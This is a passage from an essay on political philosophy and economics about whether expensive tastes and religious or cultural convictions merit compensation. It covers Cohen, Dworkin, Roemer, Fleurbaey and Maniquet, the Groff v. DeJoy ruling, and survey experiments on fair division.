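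Cohen had answered a similar argument about music by separating the taste from the price of satisfying it. He could not do that here, because the man's burden is guilt rather than a price that happens to be high. Cohen considered three replies.

He could say that the man chose his religion and must live with the results. Cohen rejected this because most people acquire their religion through their upbringing, as they do their language. A convinced believer also doesn't choose to keep his faith, just as he doesn't choose to keep believing that the world is round.

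Cohen could also deny that compensation is so odd. The believer can hardly ask for it himself, but his neighbours may think that God has commanded no such suffering. Cohen wondered whether they might give him priority for scarce recreational facilities if they cannot persuade him of this and the belief is sapping his life. He saw no obvious reason why the man's own view of what he is owed should be decisive. But this reply would not persuade neighbours who share the believer's religion, since they agree that he should feel guilty.

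Cohen therefore revised his principle. Egalitarians should compensate people for a disadvantage only if it does not result from their choices and they would choose to be without it. The guilty believer fails the second condition because he would keep his guilt even if he could give it up.

This amends Cohen's theory, which had treated choice as the only alternative to bad luck. The believer's suffering comes from neither. He has not actually made the choice that he would make. Cohen thought the amendment had "entirely negligible" implications for policy, and he is probably right about adults who feel guilty about their sins.

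This matters more when an upbringing has taught someone to accept being worse off. Suppose a woman grows up believing that God does not want women to be educated, and as an adult she would refuse schooling if the state offered it. She did not choose the belief, but the revised rule gives her no claim because she would not choose to be without the disadvantage. Sen distrusted felt satisfaction because people adjust to hardship, and much the same worry applies to the revision. Cohen could limit it to convictions formed under fair conditions, but officials would then have to judge how citizens came by their religions. Alternatively, he could return to his question of why the believer's own view should be decisive, which is at least as pressing in her case as in the guilty man's.

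### When the cost is part of the commitment

The revised rule excludes a cost only if it is so closely connected with a person's commitment that he would not choose to be without that cost. Many other costs accompany a commitment only because of circumstances, such as where a shrine is or how few people like a composer. The table applies the rule to four people, assuming that none of them chose their conviction or taste.

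| Burden | Would the person choose to be without it? | Result under the revised rule |
|---|---|---|
| Guilt that a religion tells its followers to feel | No, he thinks he should feel it | No claim |
| The cost of a pilgrimage the believer cannot afford | Yes, he would welcome a cheaper journey | A claim |
| The cost of a monument that his god requires to be expensive | No, the expense is part of the offering | No claim |
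| The lack of an affordable opera house for difficult music | Yes, she would welcome cheaper tickets | A claim |

Cohen saw nothing strange in a poor or lame believer asking for the cost of transport to a place of pilgrimage. His religion requires him to go, and the fare is only an obstacle. The case would be different if the hardship were part of the duty. A pilgrim who is required to walk barefoot cannot complain about a lack of transport, although he could still ask for somewhere to sleep if his religion attaches no importance to sleeping outdoors.

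Two believers can want the same marble monument, though the expense is part of the religious commitment for only one of them. The first wants marble because he thinks it the most fitting stone for his god, and he would be delighted to find it at half the price. The second wants it because it is expensive. If the state paid for the second man's marble, it would frustrate his commitment, because he would no longer be making the sacrifice his religion demands. He might have to start again with something more expensive.

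Lovers of Berg are in the first man's position, and Cohen thought they could campaign for somewhere to hear the music without betraying their belief in it. But he was discussing people who are not rich. Under equal access to advantage, a wealthy subscriber who cannot hear enough Berg may still be much better off than the taxpayers who would fund the opera house, once we count everything else she has.

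*Expensive Tastes and Public Funding for the Arts* gives examples that avoid this complication. Preserving an aboriginal language, or the practices of an immigrant minority, may cost a great deal and be vitally important to a few people, most of whom are not well off. If a person's level of advantage matters, these claims are stronger than the opera lovers'. Rushton (2026), in *Equality, the arts, and the problem of expensive tastes*, doubts that anyone has resolved Cohen's part of the debate in arts policy.

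Some commitments involve costs of both sorts. A woman who keeps the Sabbath gives up a day's work, and she may regard the lost wages as part of what she owes to God. If she loses her job because a new manager moves all the training to Saturdays, she is unlikely to feel the same about that loss, which her religion does not require. A judge applying Cohen's rule would have to separate the two losses, relying largely on what she says her religion requires. The rule also leaves open who should pay for the losses that merely accompany her faith.

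### Whether a minority culture is an expensive taste

Dworkin would normally leave people to bear both sorts of cost, because he assigns convictions to the person and not to her circumstances. Will Kymlicka, a Canadian political philosopher, used Dworkin's own theory to argue for helping cultural minorities. In *Liberalism, Community, and Culture* (1989), he accepted that people should be held responsible for their choices, but thought that a culture provides their options and makes those options meaningful. People therefore need membership of a secure culture before they can choose well, and lacking it is a disadvantage in their circumstances.

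Kymlicka adapted the island auction. Two ships, one much larger than the other, run aground, and the passengers bid for the island's resources by computer without meeting. Everyone is content with the result until they come ashore and find that the two groups have different languages and cultures. The larger group's language will become the language of work, and later of the schools and courts. Members of the smaller group must spend some of their shares on maintaining their own culture, which the majority can do for nothing. They would now prefer to have been on the larger ship, though nobody on either ship has chosen a more expensive way of life.

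The example shows why a minority language is different from a taste for claret, but the same reasoning does not apply to everything people value in their cultures. Someone who can deal with a doctor or an employer only in her own language loses many options if no one else speaks it. Someone who goes without an expensive festival dish loses much less, and it is hard to say that she needs the dish to make meaningful choices. Her claim looks more like Paul's claim to photography.

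Kymlicka argued that national minorities, such as indigenous peoples, should have stronger rights than immigrants, partly because most immigrants chose to leave their original cultures. Knight, in *Liberal Multiculturalism Reconsidered*, objects that this is unfair to later generations. An immigrant's daughter did not choose to move, so her parents' decision is no reason to give her weaker rights than a child from a national minority. Knight also argues that strong cultural protections can reduce freedom and equality, and suggests that gradual and inclusive assimilation may do more for minorities' opportunities.

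In *Bearing the Consequences of Belief* (1994), the British political theorist Peter Jones rejected the assumption that unchosen convictions should be treated like other unchosen disadvantages. He agreed that people do not choose what to believe, but argued that they should still ordinarily bear the consequences of their beliefs. A believer thinks her belief is true, so it does not merely afflict her as an illness does, and it would be strange for her to pass its burdens on to people who think it false.

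This is a good reason not to compensate the guilty believer, whose burden comes entirely from what he believes. It is less decisive for the woman who loses her job over Saturday training. Her loss results from both her belief and a timetable written by other people, who may have designed it to suit their own day of rest. Even if she should bear the consequences of her belief, we still have to decide which consequences come from the belief and which from the timetable.

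Brian Barry took a harder line in *Culture and Equality* (2001). He compared someone who cannot drive because of a physical disability with someone whose religion forbids driving, and thought that the first lacks an opportunity while the second has one and declines to use it. In his view, a law that applies equally to everyone is not unfair just because it burdens some people more than others because of their beliefs.

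Barry also attacked the practice of exempting minorities from general rules. He argued that if motorcycle helmets save enough lives to justify requiring everyone to wear them, the same reason applies to Sikhs in turbans. He thought that if the reason is not strong enough to justify requiring Sikhs to wear helmets, the state should usually let everyone ride without one. He allowed exceptions on pragmatic grounds, but not as a general requirement of equality.

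The dilemma leaves out that the same rule can burden people very differently. A helmet requirement is a nuisance to most riders, but it may force an observant Sikh to give up either his motorcycle or a religious duty. A legislature could reasonably think that safety justifies the nuisance but not the greater sacrifice, and a few exemptions would preserve most of the safety benefit. Barry could reply that this measures the believer's burden by his preferences, so a biker who passionately loves the wind in his hair should be exempt too.

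In *Cultural Exemptions, Expensive Tastes, and Equal Opportunities* (2006), Jonathan Quong distinguished religious and cultural commitments from expensive tastes by looking at whether people can combine those commitments with important opportunities such as work and education. Suppose an office opens on Saturday and closes on Sunday. Barry would say that a Christian and a Jewish applicant have the same chance of the job. But the Christian can take the job and keep her day of rest, while the Jewish applicant has to give up one of them. Quong thought that fair equality of opportunity could require an exemption in such cases.

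Quong's argument does not depend on showing that people who seek exemptions had no choice about being religious. He pointed out that a theory based on choice and luck has trouble explaining why immigrants should receive accommodations, given that they chose to move. His own view avoids this problem because immigrants still need fair access to jobs and schools after they arrive. It also supports exempting a Sikh builder from wearing a hard hat more clearly than exempting a Sikh who rides a motorcycle for pleasure from wearing a helmet, since only the builder needs the exemption to work in his occupation.

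This approach gives much less help to people whose convictions are expensive outside work and education. The poor pilgrim can have a job and still be unable to afford his journey. To claim help, he would need Cohen's argument, or an argument that society should add pilgrimage to the interests that justify a fair share of religious resources.

Rawls thought the wine drinker could revise his tastes in light of the resources he expected. *Equal treatment and exemptions* (2012) argues that people cannot revise religious and cultural commitments in this way, which gives another reason to distinguish convictions from tastes. That is often true, but it does not always separate religion from taste. Nora may be no more able to stop loving Berg than a believer is to give up a faith, and some people change their religion when they marry. Quong's question about which opportunities a person must give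 up is a clearer guide here than a general claim that convictions are harder to change.

People who change religion also expose a limit in theories based on Dworkin's. In *Equality, Responsibility, and Culture*, Quong criticises Alan Patten's attempt to present minority rights as a continuation of equality of resources. He argues that Dworkin's theory gives no basis in justice for accommodating people disadvantaged by voluntarily changing their religious or cultural commitments. On this view, a convert whose new religion conflicts with his job would need a different theory to justify a claim to accommodation.

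### Groff's Sundays

American employment law protects converts as well as people born into a faith. The Civil Rights Act of 1964, as amended in 1972, requires employers to accommodate employees' religious practices unless doing so would cause "undue hardship". In *Groff v. DeJoy* (2023), the US Supreme Court explained how much cost an employer must accept.

Gerald Groff, an Evangelical Christian who believed that Sunday was for worship and rest, began delivering mail for the Postal Service in 2012. His job generally did not involve Sunday work until the Postal Service agreed to deliver parcels for Amazon. He moved to a rural station with seven employees that made no Sunday deliveries, but the station began making them in 2017. When he refused to work on Sundays, his colleagues covered for him, and during the busiest months even the postmaster delivered parcels. After being disciplined repeatedly,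 Groff resigned in 2019 and sued.

Groff had bad price luck, because his conviction stayed the same while living by it became harder. The facts were different in *Trans World Airlines v. Hardison* (1977), the case that lower courts had been following. Larry Hardison became a Sabbath observer after the airline hired him. At first he avoided the conflict by working nights. He then moved to a day shift in another building to spend evenings with his wife, and there he lacked the seniority to take Saturdays off. A luck egalitarian would ask how far Hardison had brought the problem on himself, but the Court ruled against him mainly because his colleagues had a right to the shifts they had earned through seniority.

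One sentence in that decision suggested that anything more than a trivial cost was an undue hardship. Thurgood Marshall, dissenting, calculated that paying other workers overtime for three months would cost the airline $150, or about $1,250 in 2022 dollars. Continuing the arrangement indefinitely would have cost $600 a year, or roughly $5,000 today. Many lower courts took the sentence literally, and one found undue hardship in asking Walmart to help a prospective manager arrange voluntary shift swaps.

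In *Groff*, the justices unanimously rejected the trivial-cost test. An employer must now show that an accommodation would bring "substantial increased costs in relation to the conduct of its particular business". It must also consider alternatives such as voluntary swaps before refusing. The Court sent the case back to the lower courts without deciding whether Groff should win.

Effects on colleagues count only if they in turn affect the business. Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Ketanji Brown Jackson, added that hardship for employees may affect the business, because running a business includes managing its workers. But the Court held that colleagues' hostility to a religion, or to accommodating it at all, can never make a hardship undue. Dworkin similarly refused to let a bigot's disappointment affect anyone's share. The Court and Dworkin both let other people's preferences help determine what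 a commitment costs, but exclude some of those preferences.

Courts have applied the new test in favor of both workers and employers. By the end of 2024, at least four federal appeals courts had revived cases to reconsider them under *Groff*, according to Bloomberg Government's *Courts Develop Hardship Test for Worker Religious Accommodations* (2024). *Three religious accommodation trends*, a review by the law firm Constangy, reports that an appeals court in 2025 allowed employers to rely on nonfinancial hardship. In *Carolyn Hall v. Sheppard Pratt Health System*, Judge Wynn (2025) agreed with the lower court that exempting a hospital worker who refused COVID-19 vaccination would have endangered patients.

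These rulings show that courts can divide the cost of a commitment without deciding whether its holder chose it. Because they interpret a statute, they cannot show that Barry was wrong about what justice requires. Workers may also still face personal questions, because they may have to show that their beliefs are sincere. The Office of Congressional Workplace Rights (2026) covers sincerity in a separate part of its outline of the law.

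The legal test is also a poor measure of what society owes a believer, because it depends on the employer. The Postal Service has more than 600,000 employees and may be able to absorb a cost that would be substantial for a shop with seven. Of two people with the same faith who both need Sundays off, one can therefore be entitled to them while the other is not. If justice entitles both to the day off, the public could reimburse the shop for the extra wages, so that a worker's claim doesn't depend on where she works.

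## Working out how much compensation is due

If the public reimburses a small shop for covering a worker's Sundays, the wage bill determines the amount. Most claims to compensation are harder to measure, because a person's income or welfare usually results from both luck and choice. Anyone who wants to correct for luck alone has to decide how much of the result to attribute to it. Economists who tried to use the choice test to calculate compensation found that it contains two principles, which can require different amounts.

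### Four workers

Fleurbaey and Maniquet (2006) distinguish two principles in *Compensation and Responsibility*. The principle of compensation holds that people who differ only in things they are not responsible for should end up equally well off. The principle of natural reward holds that people who differ only in things they are responsible for should receive equal transfers, so that the state neither adds to nor takes away from the results of their choices.

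Suppose four people each have an hourly wage c of £1 or £3, which depends on talents nobody chose, and each chooses to work r hours, either one or three, earning c times r. The four have the combinations (c, r) = (1,1), (1,3), (3,1) and (3,3), so they earn £1, £3, £3 and £9. The state can redistribute this £16 but cannot add to it, and nothing the state does changes how many hours each person works.

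Compensation requires the two people who work one hour to end up with the same amount. They earn £1 and £3, so the low-wage worker's transfer must exceed the high-wage worker's by £2. The two who work three hours earn £3 and £9, so their transfers must differ by £6. But natural reward requires the state to give both low-wage workers the same transfer, and to do the same for both high-wage workers. The difference between the low-wage and high-wage transfers must then be the same at one hour as at three, so the state cannot satisfy both principles.

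The conflict arises because earnings are wages multiplied by hours. If each person instead earned c plus r, they would start with £2, £4, £4 and £6. The state could then satisfy both principles by taking £1 from each high-wage worker and giving £1 to each low-wage worker, leaving £3, £5, £3 and £5. Fleurbaey and Maniquet show that, when transfers add to people's outcomes, the two principles are compatible only if the effects of luck and choice can also be added together.

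The causes of an expensive taste often multiply each other's effects. Suppose a man's weekly wine bill depends on the palate he was born with and how much he trained it. The bill is again £1 with neither a sensitive palate nor training, £3 with only one of them, and £9 with both. A sensitive palate therefore adds £2 if he never trained it and £6 if he did. If Louis has both, we cannot say how much of his £9 is bad luck until we decide which of these comparisons to use.

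### Two compromises

Fleurbaey and Bossert (1996), in *Redistribution and compensation*, worked out which principles lead to each of two families of compromise. The first is conditional equality. We choose a reference number of hours, calculate what everyone would earn by working those hours, and find the transfers that would equalise these imaginary incomes. We then apply the same transfers to the workers' actual incomes. If the reference is one hour, the imaginary incomes are £1, £1, £3 and £3. Their average is £2, so each low-wage worker receives £1 and each high-wage worker pays £1.

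The second is egalitarian equivalence. We choose a reference wage, give everyone what their actual hours would earn at that wage, and divide the rest equally. At a reference wage of £1, the four would first get £1, £3, £1 and £3, which uses £8 of the £16. The other £8 gives them £2 more each.

| | (1,1) | (1,3) | (3,1) | (3,3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before transfers | 1 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Conditional equality, reference r = 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
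| Conditional equality, reference r = 3 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Egalitarian equivalence, reference c = 1 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Egalitarian equivalence, reference c = 3 | 1 | 7 | 1 | 7 |

Conditional equality satisfies natural reward, because people with the same wage always receive or pay the same amount, but it does not fully compensate for unequal wages. With a reference of one hour, the people who work one hour end up equal, but of those who work three hours, the low-wage worker has £4 and the high-wage worker £8. Egalitarian equivalence provides full compensation but violates natural reward. With a reference wage of £1, the high-wage worker who works one hour pays nothing, while the one who works three hours pays £4.

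The choice of reference also changes who pays. Under conditional equality, each high-wage worker pays £1 if the reference is one hour and £3 if it is three. In the second case, the one who works one hour loses all her earnings, because the state bases her tax on what she could have earned in three. Arneson's surgeon, who wanted control of her own time, would have good reason to object. Under egalitarian equivalence with a reference wage of £1, the high-wage worker with long hours pays the entire £4, and the two low-wage workers share it. If the reference wage is £3, each high-wage worker pays £2, and the full £4 goes to the low-wage worker with long hours.

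Some requirements favor one reference over another. Fleurbaey and Maniquet report work by Alexander Cappelen and Bertil Tungodden showing that the reference must be the lowest wage if we require, among other conditions, that nobody should lose when someone else works harder. The opposite requirement, that nobody should gain when someone else works harder, leads to the highest wage. The first requirement seems more natural, but neither follows from the idea that people should bear the results of their choices.

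We could avoid choosing between the two references by averaging the results of the two versions of egalitarian equivalence, which gives £2, £6, £2 and £6. Another advantage is that the people who work one hour still have the £4 they earned between them, and those who work three hours still have their £12. Money moves between people with different wages but not, overall, between people who chose different hours. Fleurbaey and Maniquet mention this as a weak form of natural reward. *Les théories de l'égalité des opportunités de Fleurbaey et de Roemer* also proposes a weaker principle, "reward on average", that is compatible with compensation. For a judge who starts from Cohen's view, £2, £6, £2 and £6 looks like the most defensible of these answers, though it still requires the two high-wage workers to pay different amounts.

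### Envy and insurance

Dworkin tried to determine how much compensation is due without choosing a reference. His envy test, which requires that nobody prefer another person's bundle, satisfies both principles if we count wages as part of the bundle. But no set of transfers passes the test for the low-wage worker who works three hours and the high-wage worker who works one. He would earn £6 more at her wage, so he prefers her position unless his transfer is at least £6 larger than hers. She would lose only £2 at his wage, so she prefers his position once his transfer is more than £2 larger than hers.

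Dworkin's solution was an imaginary insurance market, in which people decide how much cover to buy before they know their luck. Roemer showed in the 1980s that such insurance can move money in the wrong direction, from disabled people to healthy ones. Suppose a person has an equal chance of being healthy or disabled, and that her welfare is the square root of her money, multiplied by three if she is healthy. She must divide £10 between the two outcomes. She maximises her expected welfare by choosing £9 if healthy and £1 if disabled, because the same amount of money gives her more welfare when she is healthy.

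This does not happen with every disability. Someone who might need a wheelchair has an obvious reason to want more money if she turns out to need one. But under the example's assumptions, imaginary insurance would make the claret lover poorer, which affects Cohen's suggestion that people might have insured against ending up with expensive tastes. A person with an expensive taste gets less satisfaction from the same money, so an insurance buyer might prefer to have more money if her tastes turn out to be cheap. Whether she does depends on how quickly extra money loses its value for her.

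### Roemer's theorem

Roemer also questioned whether equality of resources is a separate ideal from equality of welfare. In *Equality of Resources Implies Equality of Welfare*, Roemer (1986) set out conditions that a rule for equalising resources should meet, and proved that the only rule meeting them across a wide range of economies is the one that gives everyone equal welfare. If equality of resources does imply equality of welfare, Dworkin cannot appeal to equal resources to deny Louis compensation.

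Scanlon examined a version of the theorem with six axioms and concentrated on four of them:

- The rule depends only on the quantities of goods and the welfare people get from them, so it cannot treat food differently from wine.
- The rule never selects a division if another would make someone better off and nobody worse off.
- When the total supply of resources grows, nobody's welfare falls.
- If dividing some goods has the same effects on welfare in two societies, the rule divides them in the same way in both, even if one society has extra goods that are already distributed.

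Roemer motivated the last of these, a consistency axiom, with a story about Andrea and Bob, who get different amounts of welfare from corn because their bodies have different levels of endorphins. To illustrate the argument with our own numbers, suppose there are 8 bushels of corn, and each bushel gives Andrea three units of welfare and Bob one. An equal division leaves her with 12 units and him with 4. But if endorphins are a hidden resource, Bob has fewer resources than Andrea, and a resource egalitarian has reason to give him 6 of the 8 bushels, which leaves each of them with 6 units of welfare.

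Now suppose two people have the same endorphins, but one gets three units from each bushel while the other gets only one because he has trained himself to like better food. The effects on welfare are the same as before, so the axiom requires the same division, with 6 bushels for the man who trained himself. We can describe almost any difference in welfare as if a hidden resource caused it, so a rule that compensates for hidden resources will compensate for nearly all such differences.

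Dworkin can reject the consistency axiom. Bob lacks something that would make his life better by his own standards, whereas the other man has a preference he may be glad of. As Scanlon argues, the most natural reason to treat the two cases alike is that welfare includes everything relevant to justice, and a resource egalitarian denies this. Dworkin can accept that endorphins count without accepting the axiom, because the axiom also covers cases where nothing is hidden.

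Dworkin also has to reject the axiom about growing resources, because his auction violates it. Suppose one islander wants only claret, while the other two each want 40 loaves and will spend any remaining shells on claret. They each have 100 shells, and the island has 30 bottles and 60 loaves. The bread lovers spend everything on bread, and the claret lover gets all 30 bottles. If the island had 90 loaves, bread would be free, all three would spend their shells on claret, and each would get 10 bottles. The extra bread would therefore make the claret lover worse off. Scanlon thought a resource egalitarian could require that nobody's bundle shrink as resources grow, without requiring that nobody's welfare fall. Even that version needs a measure of bundle size that counts more than bottles.

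The theorem therefore shows that a resource egalitarian has to say which things count as resources and why, since a rule based only on quantities and welfare has to treat Bob and the man who trained himself alike. It does not show that Louis should get his claret. Roemer similarly thought that principles of justice must take account of which goods people are dividing, and he did not recommend equality of welfare. Scanlon agreed, and proposed justifying a list of resources by interests that people with different preferences share, such as food, shelter and education. He noted that education can change people's preferences, and that people do not think they have reason to change their preferences whenever doing so would make them more satisfied.

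In *Impartiality, priority, and solidarity in the theory of justice*, Moreno-Ternero and Roemer (2005) later described a middle position between equal welfare and equal incomes. They showed that rules meeting their three requirements equalise some index that combines resources and welfare. Cohen wanted to count both but had no systematic way to combine them, so this result gives his approach a clearer form. But the result covers a class of indices, so someone must still decide how much a loss of welfare counts against a gain in resources.

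### Comparing people with others from the same background

Roemer (2002) credited Dworkin with coming close to the right account by separating preferences from endowments that people had no part in choosing. Roemer's own method, developed in the 1990s, uses statistics to separate what people are responsible for from what they are not. We first decide which circumstances people are not responsible for, such as their parents' income, and group people who share them into types. Two people of different types count as having exercised responsibility equally if they rank at the same percentile within their own types.

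Suppose that adults raised in homes where people drank fine wine spend a median of £40 a week on wine, and adults raised in other homes spend a median of £5. A woman from the first group who spends £40 is typical of people with her upbringing, so Roemer would compare her with someone from the second group who spends £5. If she has less welfare than that person, the difference counts as the effect of her upbringing, and she has a claim to compensation. A man from the second group who spends £40 may be near the top of his group, and he has to bear the result of spending more than is typical for it.

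This needs only survey data, so it is much less intrusive than sending officials to ask people how they acquired their tastes. Researchers have used similar comparisons to study incomes. Fleurbaey and Maniquet describe an American study in which people from poor families at the 65th percentile of their group had the same income as people from rich families at the 40th percentile of theirs.

Roemer's method assumes that we can rank everyone of the same type on a single scale that reflects their responsible choices. But two women who each spend £40 may have reached the same percentile for different reasons. One may have struggled for years to spend less, while the other never tried. The method treats them alike because it attributes every difference within a type to responsibility, including differences caused by luck that the types leave out. Defining types by more circumstances reduces this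 problem but makes each type smaller. If we kept adding circumstances until each person was her own type, the method would hold no one responsible for anything and would amount to equality of welfare.

To choose between policies, Roemer takes the welfare of the worst-off type at each level of effort and averages these figures across levels. By this criterion, paying the four workers £3, £5, £3 and £5 is better than paying them £2, £4, £2 and £8. The lowest incomes at the two levels of effort are £3 and £5 under the first policy, which average £4, and £2 and £4 under the second, which average £3. But £1, £7, £1 and £7 also averages £4, as does giving everyone £4, so the criterion counts all three as equally good. It compensates for differences in wages but doesn't settle how much more people should get for working longer.

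In other cases, Roemer's criterion can be very harsh on people with expensive tastes. In an example from Fleurbaey and Maniquet, a person's welfare is her money plus her unchosen background, multiplied by a factor for which she is responsible. We can take this factor to measure how easily she is pleased. Background and factor are each either 1 or 3, and the state has 16 units of money to divide among four people. If it equalizes money plus background, those who are hard to please have 6 units of welfare and the others have 18. Roemer's criterion gives this policy a score of 12. Giving all the money to the two people who are easy to please scores 15.5, because they turn each unit of money into three units of welfare.

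Rawls and Dworkin would leave a person with an expensive taste with an ordinary share, but this criterion gives her no money at all. It may instead give more money to people who are hard to please if extra welfare becomes harder to produce as people have more of it. People's shares thus depend on how efficiently they turn money into welfare, which is a strange basis for rewarding responsible choice.

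### Equivalent incomes

Roemer's criterion requires a common scale of welfare, and Arrow pointed out that people's choices do not provide one. Marc Fleurbaey, a French economist, has defended measures that require only people's rankings of their options. He and Maniquet show that the main rules for dividing compensation do not require comparisons of satisfaction, because the rules are meant to equalize people's situations, counting both money and personal characteristics.

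Suppose Anna and Peter each have £30,000 a year and the same chronic illness. Anna would be willing to live on £18,000 if she could be healthy, while Peter would accept no less than £27,000. These figures are their equivalent incomes, the amounts that, combined with good health, they would each consider as good as what they have now. Anna's is lower, so an egalitarian would help her first, regardless of which of them is more cheerful. This approach is a form of egalitarian equivalence with good health as the reference.

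One practical reason for this measure is that it avoids asking how happy people are. Fleurbaey and Maniquet also defend it on ethical grounds, arguing that if people are responsible for their own aims, their level of satisfaction should not by itself affect their shares. Roemer and Trannoy make the related criticism that equal welfare fails to hold people responsible for how they turn outcomes into satisfaction. Respecting people's preferences still matters, because it lets Anna and Peter decide for themselves how bad the illness is, without an official list that gives health the same weight for everyone.

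The equivalent-income measure handles several of Cohen's examples well. Tiny Tim may be perfectly happy, but he would presumably give up a lot of money to be able to walk, so he has a claim. So does the man whose arms hurt after he moves them. Two healthy people with £30,000 each have the same equivalent income, even if one is content with beer and the other is miserable without claret. On this measure, the claret lover has no claim, whether or not he chose his taste.

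A gloomy person could have a claim to compensation if the reference includes a cheerful temperament as well as good health. Fleurbaey and Maniquet stress that their model doesn't settle which characteristics belong in the reference. Cohen could add an unchosen love of claret to the list of things that call for compensation, and the formulas would work just as well. The economists have therefore not resolved his dispute with Dworkin about what belongs on that list.

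Anna and Peter are equally ill, but Anna gets more help because she minds the illness more, which is a different kind of expensive taste. Fleurbaey and Maniquet cite the philosopher Philippe Van Parijs for the objection that society should not accept two different valuations of the same handicap. In one of their examples, full compensation gives 5 units to a disadvantaged person who cares a lot about what he lacks and about 4.3 to one who cares less. Conditional equality avoids this difference by applying one set of reference preferences to everyone, so Anna and Peter would receive the same. But if those preferences give health little weight, Anna may receive far less than she thinks would make up for her illness.

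*Distributing fairly*, a chapter by Fleurbaey, traces the basic conflict to cases like this, in which characteristics that people are responsible for affect how much their circumstances matter compared with transfers. If Anna is responsible for her concern for her health, natural reward gives her no more than Peter, but full compensation for illness would require giving her more. Giving her more seems right to me when her concern reflects what she needs health for, such as looking after small children, and less clearly right when she is just harder to console.

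The choice of reference prices raises a similar difficulty. In Knight's example, Steve loves steak and Harry loves hamburgers, and at today's prices each has an equivalent income of £10. But Steve can now afford only one steak, which he could have bought for £2 before the price rose. If we use the old prices as the reference, his equivalent income is £2 and Harry's is still £10, so Steve has a strong claim to compensation. Dworkin would use today's prices, while Cohen could defend the old ones if Steve could not have foreseen the rise.

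## What people judge fair in surveys and experiments

Dworkin contrasted the blind child with the playboy, expecting most people to accept the child's claim and reject the playboy's. Scanlon held that people consider what someone wants help with, not just how much he wants it. Economists and psychologists have put comparable cases to respondents, but they have mostly varied needs, effort and risk rather than whether someone chose, cultivated or inherited a taste.

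### Twelve grapefruit and twelve avocados

In *On Dividing Justly*, Yaari and Bar-Hillel (1984) asked people how to divide 12 grapefruit and 12 avocados justly between Jones and Smith, who could not trade afterwards. In one version, both men want the fruit only for a vitamin. Jones's body gets 100 milligrams of it from each grapefruit and none from avocados, while Smith's gets 50 from each grapefruit or avocado. In another version, the men differ in taste. Jones detests avocados and will pay up to $1 a pound for grapefruit, while Smith likes both equally and will pay up to 50 cents a pound for either.

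Most respondents were young applicants to the Hebrew University in Jerusalem. The question came at the end of their entrance examination, and they had five minutes to answer it. Each saw one version and could choose among five divisions. In other versions, Smith gets only 20 milligrams from each fruit, or will pay only 20 cents a pound. The table gives the percentage who chose each division, with a dash for divisions that were not offered. Smith gets the fruit that Jones does not get.

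| Jones receives | Vitamins, Smith gets 50 mg (163 people) | Vitamins, Smith gets 20 mg (146 people) | Liking, Smith pays 50 cents (122 people) | Liking, Smith pays 20 cents (102 people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 grapefruit and 6 avocados | 8 | 4 | 9 | 12 |
| 4 grapefruit | – | 82 | – | 6 |
| 6 grapefruit | 0 | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| 8 grapefruit | 82 | 7 | 28 | 28 |
| 9 grapefruit | 8 | – | 24 | – |
| 12 grapefruit | 2 | 3 | 35 | 47 |

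If Smith gets 50 milligrams from each fruit, giving Jones eight grapefruit leaves both men with 800 milligrams. If Smith gets only 20, Jones must get only four grapefruit for the men to be equal, and both have 400. In each case, 82% chose the equal division. When the men differed in their tastes, 28% chose the corresponding division in the version matching the first case, and only 6% did in the version matching the second.

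If we measure welfare by what Smith would pay, he has an expensive taste in the technical sense, because he needs more fruit than Jones to reach the same level of welfare. The numbers are the same in both versions, so anyone who considers only the quantities of fruit and the welfare they bring must divide the fruit the same way in both. Equality of welfare and the consistency axiom in Roemer's theorem both require this. As a group, the respondents treated the two versions very differently.

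The most popular division in the liking version gives Jones all the grapefruit and Smith all the avocados. It does not penalise Smith for being hard to please, because he gets 12 pieces of fruit he likes, as he would under an even split. Yaari and Bar-Hillel calculate that trading from equal shares would produce this division, and they identify that procedure with Dworkin's theory. But a utilitarian seeking the largest total satisfaction would also choose it, so its popularity does not show that respondents agreed with Dworkin's reasons. Hardly anyone chose this division in the vitamin version. That result need not count against Dworkin's theory, because he adds imaginary insurance for handicaps to his auction.

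*Bridging Theory and Perception in Fair Division* (2025) distinguishes two standards of fairness. A division between two people is proportional if each thinks his share is worth at least half of the whole collection, and envy-free if it passes Dworkin's envy test. Giving Jones four grapefruit and Smith eight fails both standards, since Jones would rather have Smith's fruit. Yet 82% of respondents chose this division when Smith's body used fruit badly, and only 6% did when he liked it less. Respondents seem to have been willing to leave Jones with the worse bundle to make up for Smith's metabolism, but not for his taste.

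*Judgments of Distributive Justice* (Bar-Hillel, 1992), a later paper on similar problems, reports the same contrast. People gave larger shares to those who benefited less from the goods when the goods met a need, but to those who benefited more when the goods gave pleasure.

The liking version is still an imperfect test of the wine drinker's claim. Rawls described a man who is distraught without expensive wines, but a man who will pay only 20 cents a pound for fruit may not care much about fruit. Respondents could refuse him extra because they thought he would hardly miss it. Jones, who detests one of the two fruits on offer, looks fussier than he does. The vitamin version also listed how many milligrams each man would get under each division, which made it easy to find the one that gave both men the same amount.

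Respondents did not always put needs first. Yaari and Bar-Hillel told another 52 people that Smith got only 9.1 milligrams from each fruit, so Jones would have to give up all but two grapefruit to make them equal. Only 38% chose that division, and 27% let Jones keep six. Cohen had allowed for such a limit in the case of the kidney patient.

People also cared about how goods were divided when both men had needs. In a further version, Jones can use the vitamin he needs from grapefruit only if he also gets half as much of another vitamin from avocados, while Smith needs only the avocado vitamin. The men can reach the same combinations of benefits as in the original vitamin case, but only 37% of 110 respondents chose to equalize their benefits. Another 38% chose to give Jones all the grapefruit, which Smith cannot use, and split the avocados evenly. A theory based on welfare alone would therefore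 miss more than the difference between needs and tastes.

### When a taste rests on a belief

Cohen argued in 2004 that a taste has a stronger claim if it rests on the holder's judgment that its object is valuable. One of Yaari and Bar-Hillel's questions comes close to testing this. In it, Jones believes that a grapefruit contains 100 milligrams of the vitamin and an avocado contains none. Smith believes that each contains 50, and nobody knows who is right. Of 145 respondents, 51% gave Jones eight grapefruit, which makes the men equal according to their own beliefs, and 34% divided the fruit evenly.

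If each man would pay a cent per milligram, Jones would pay $1 for a grapefruit and Smith 50 cents for either fruit. Yaari and Bar-Hillel point out that one could then describe the case in terms of tastes. Yet only 28% of respondents chose to make the men equal in the version about how much they liked the fruits. People may therefore take a preference more seriously, as Cohen did, when they know that a belief lies behind it.

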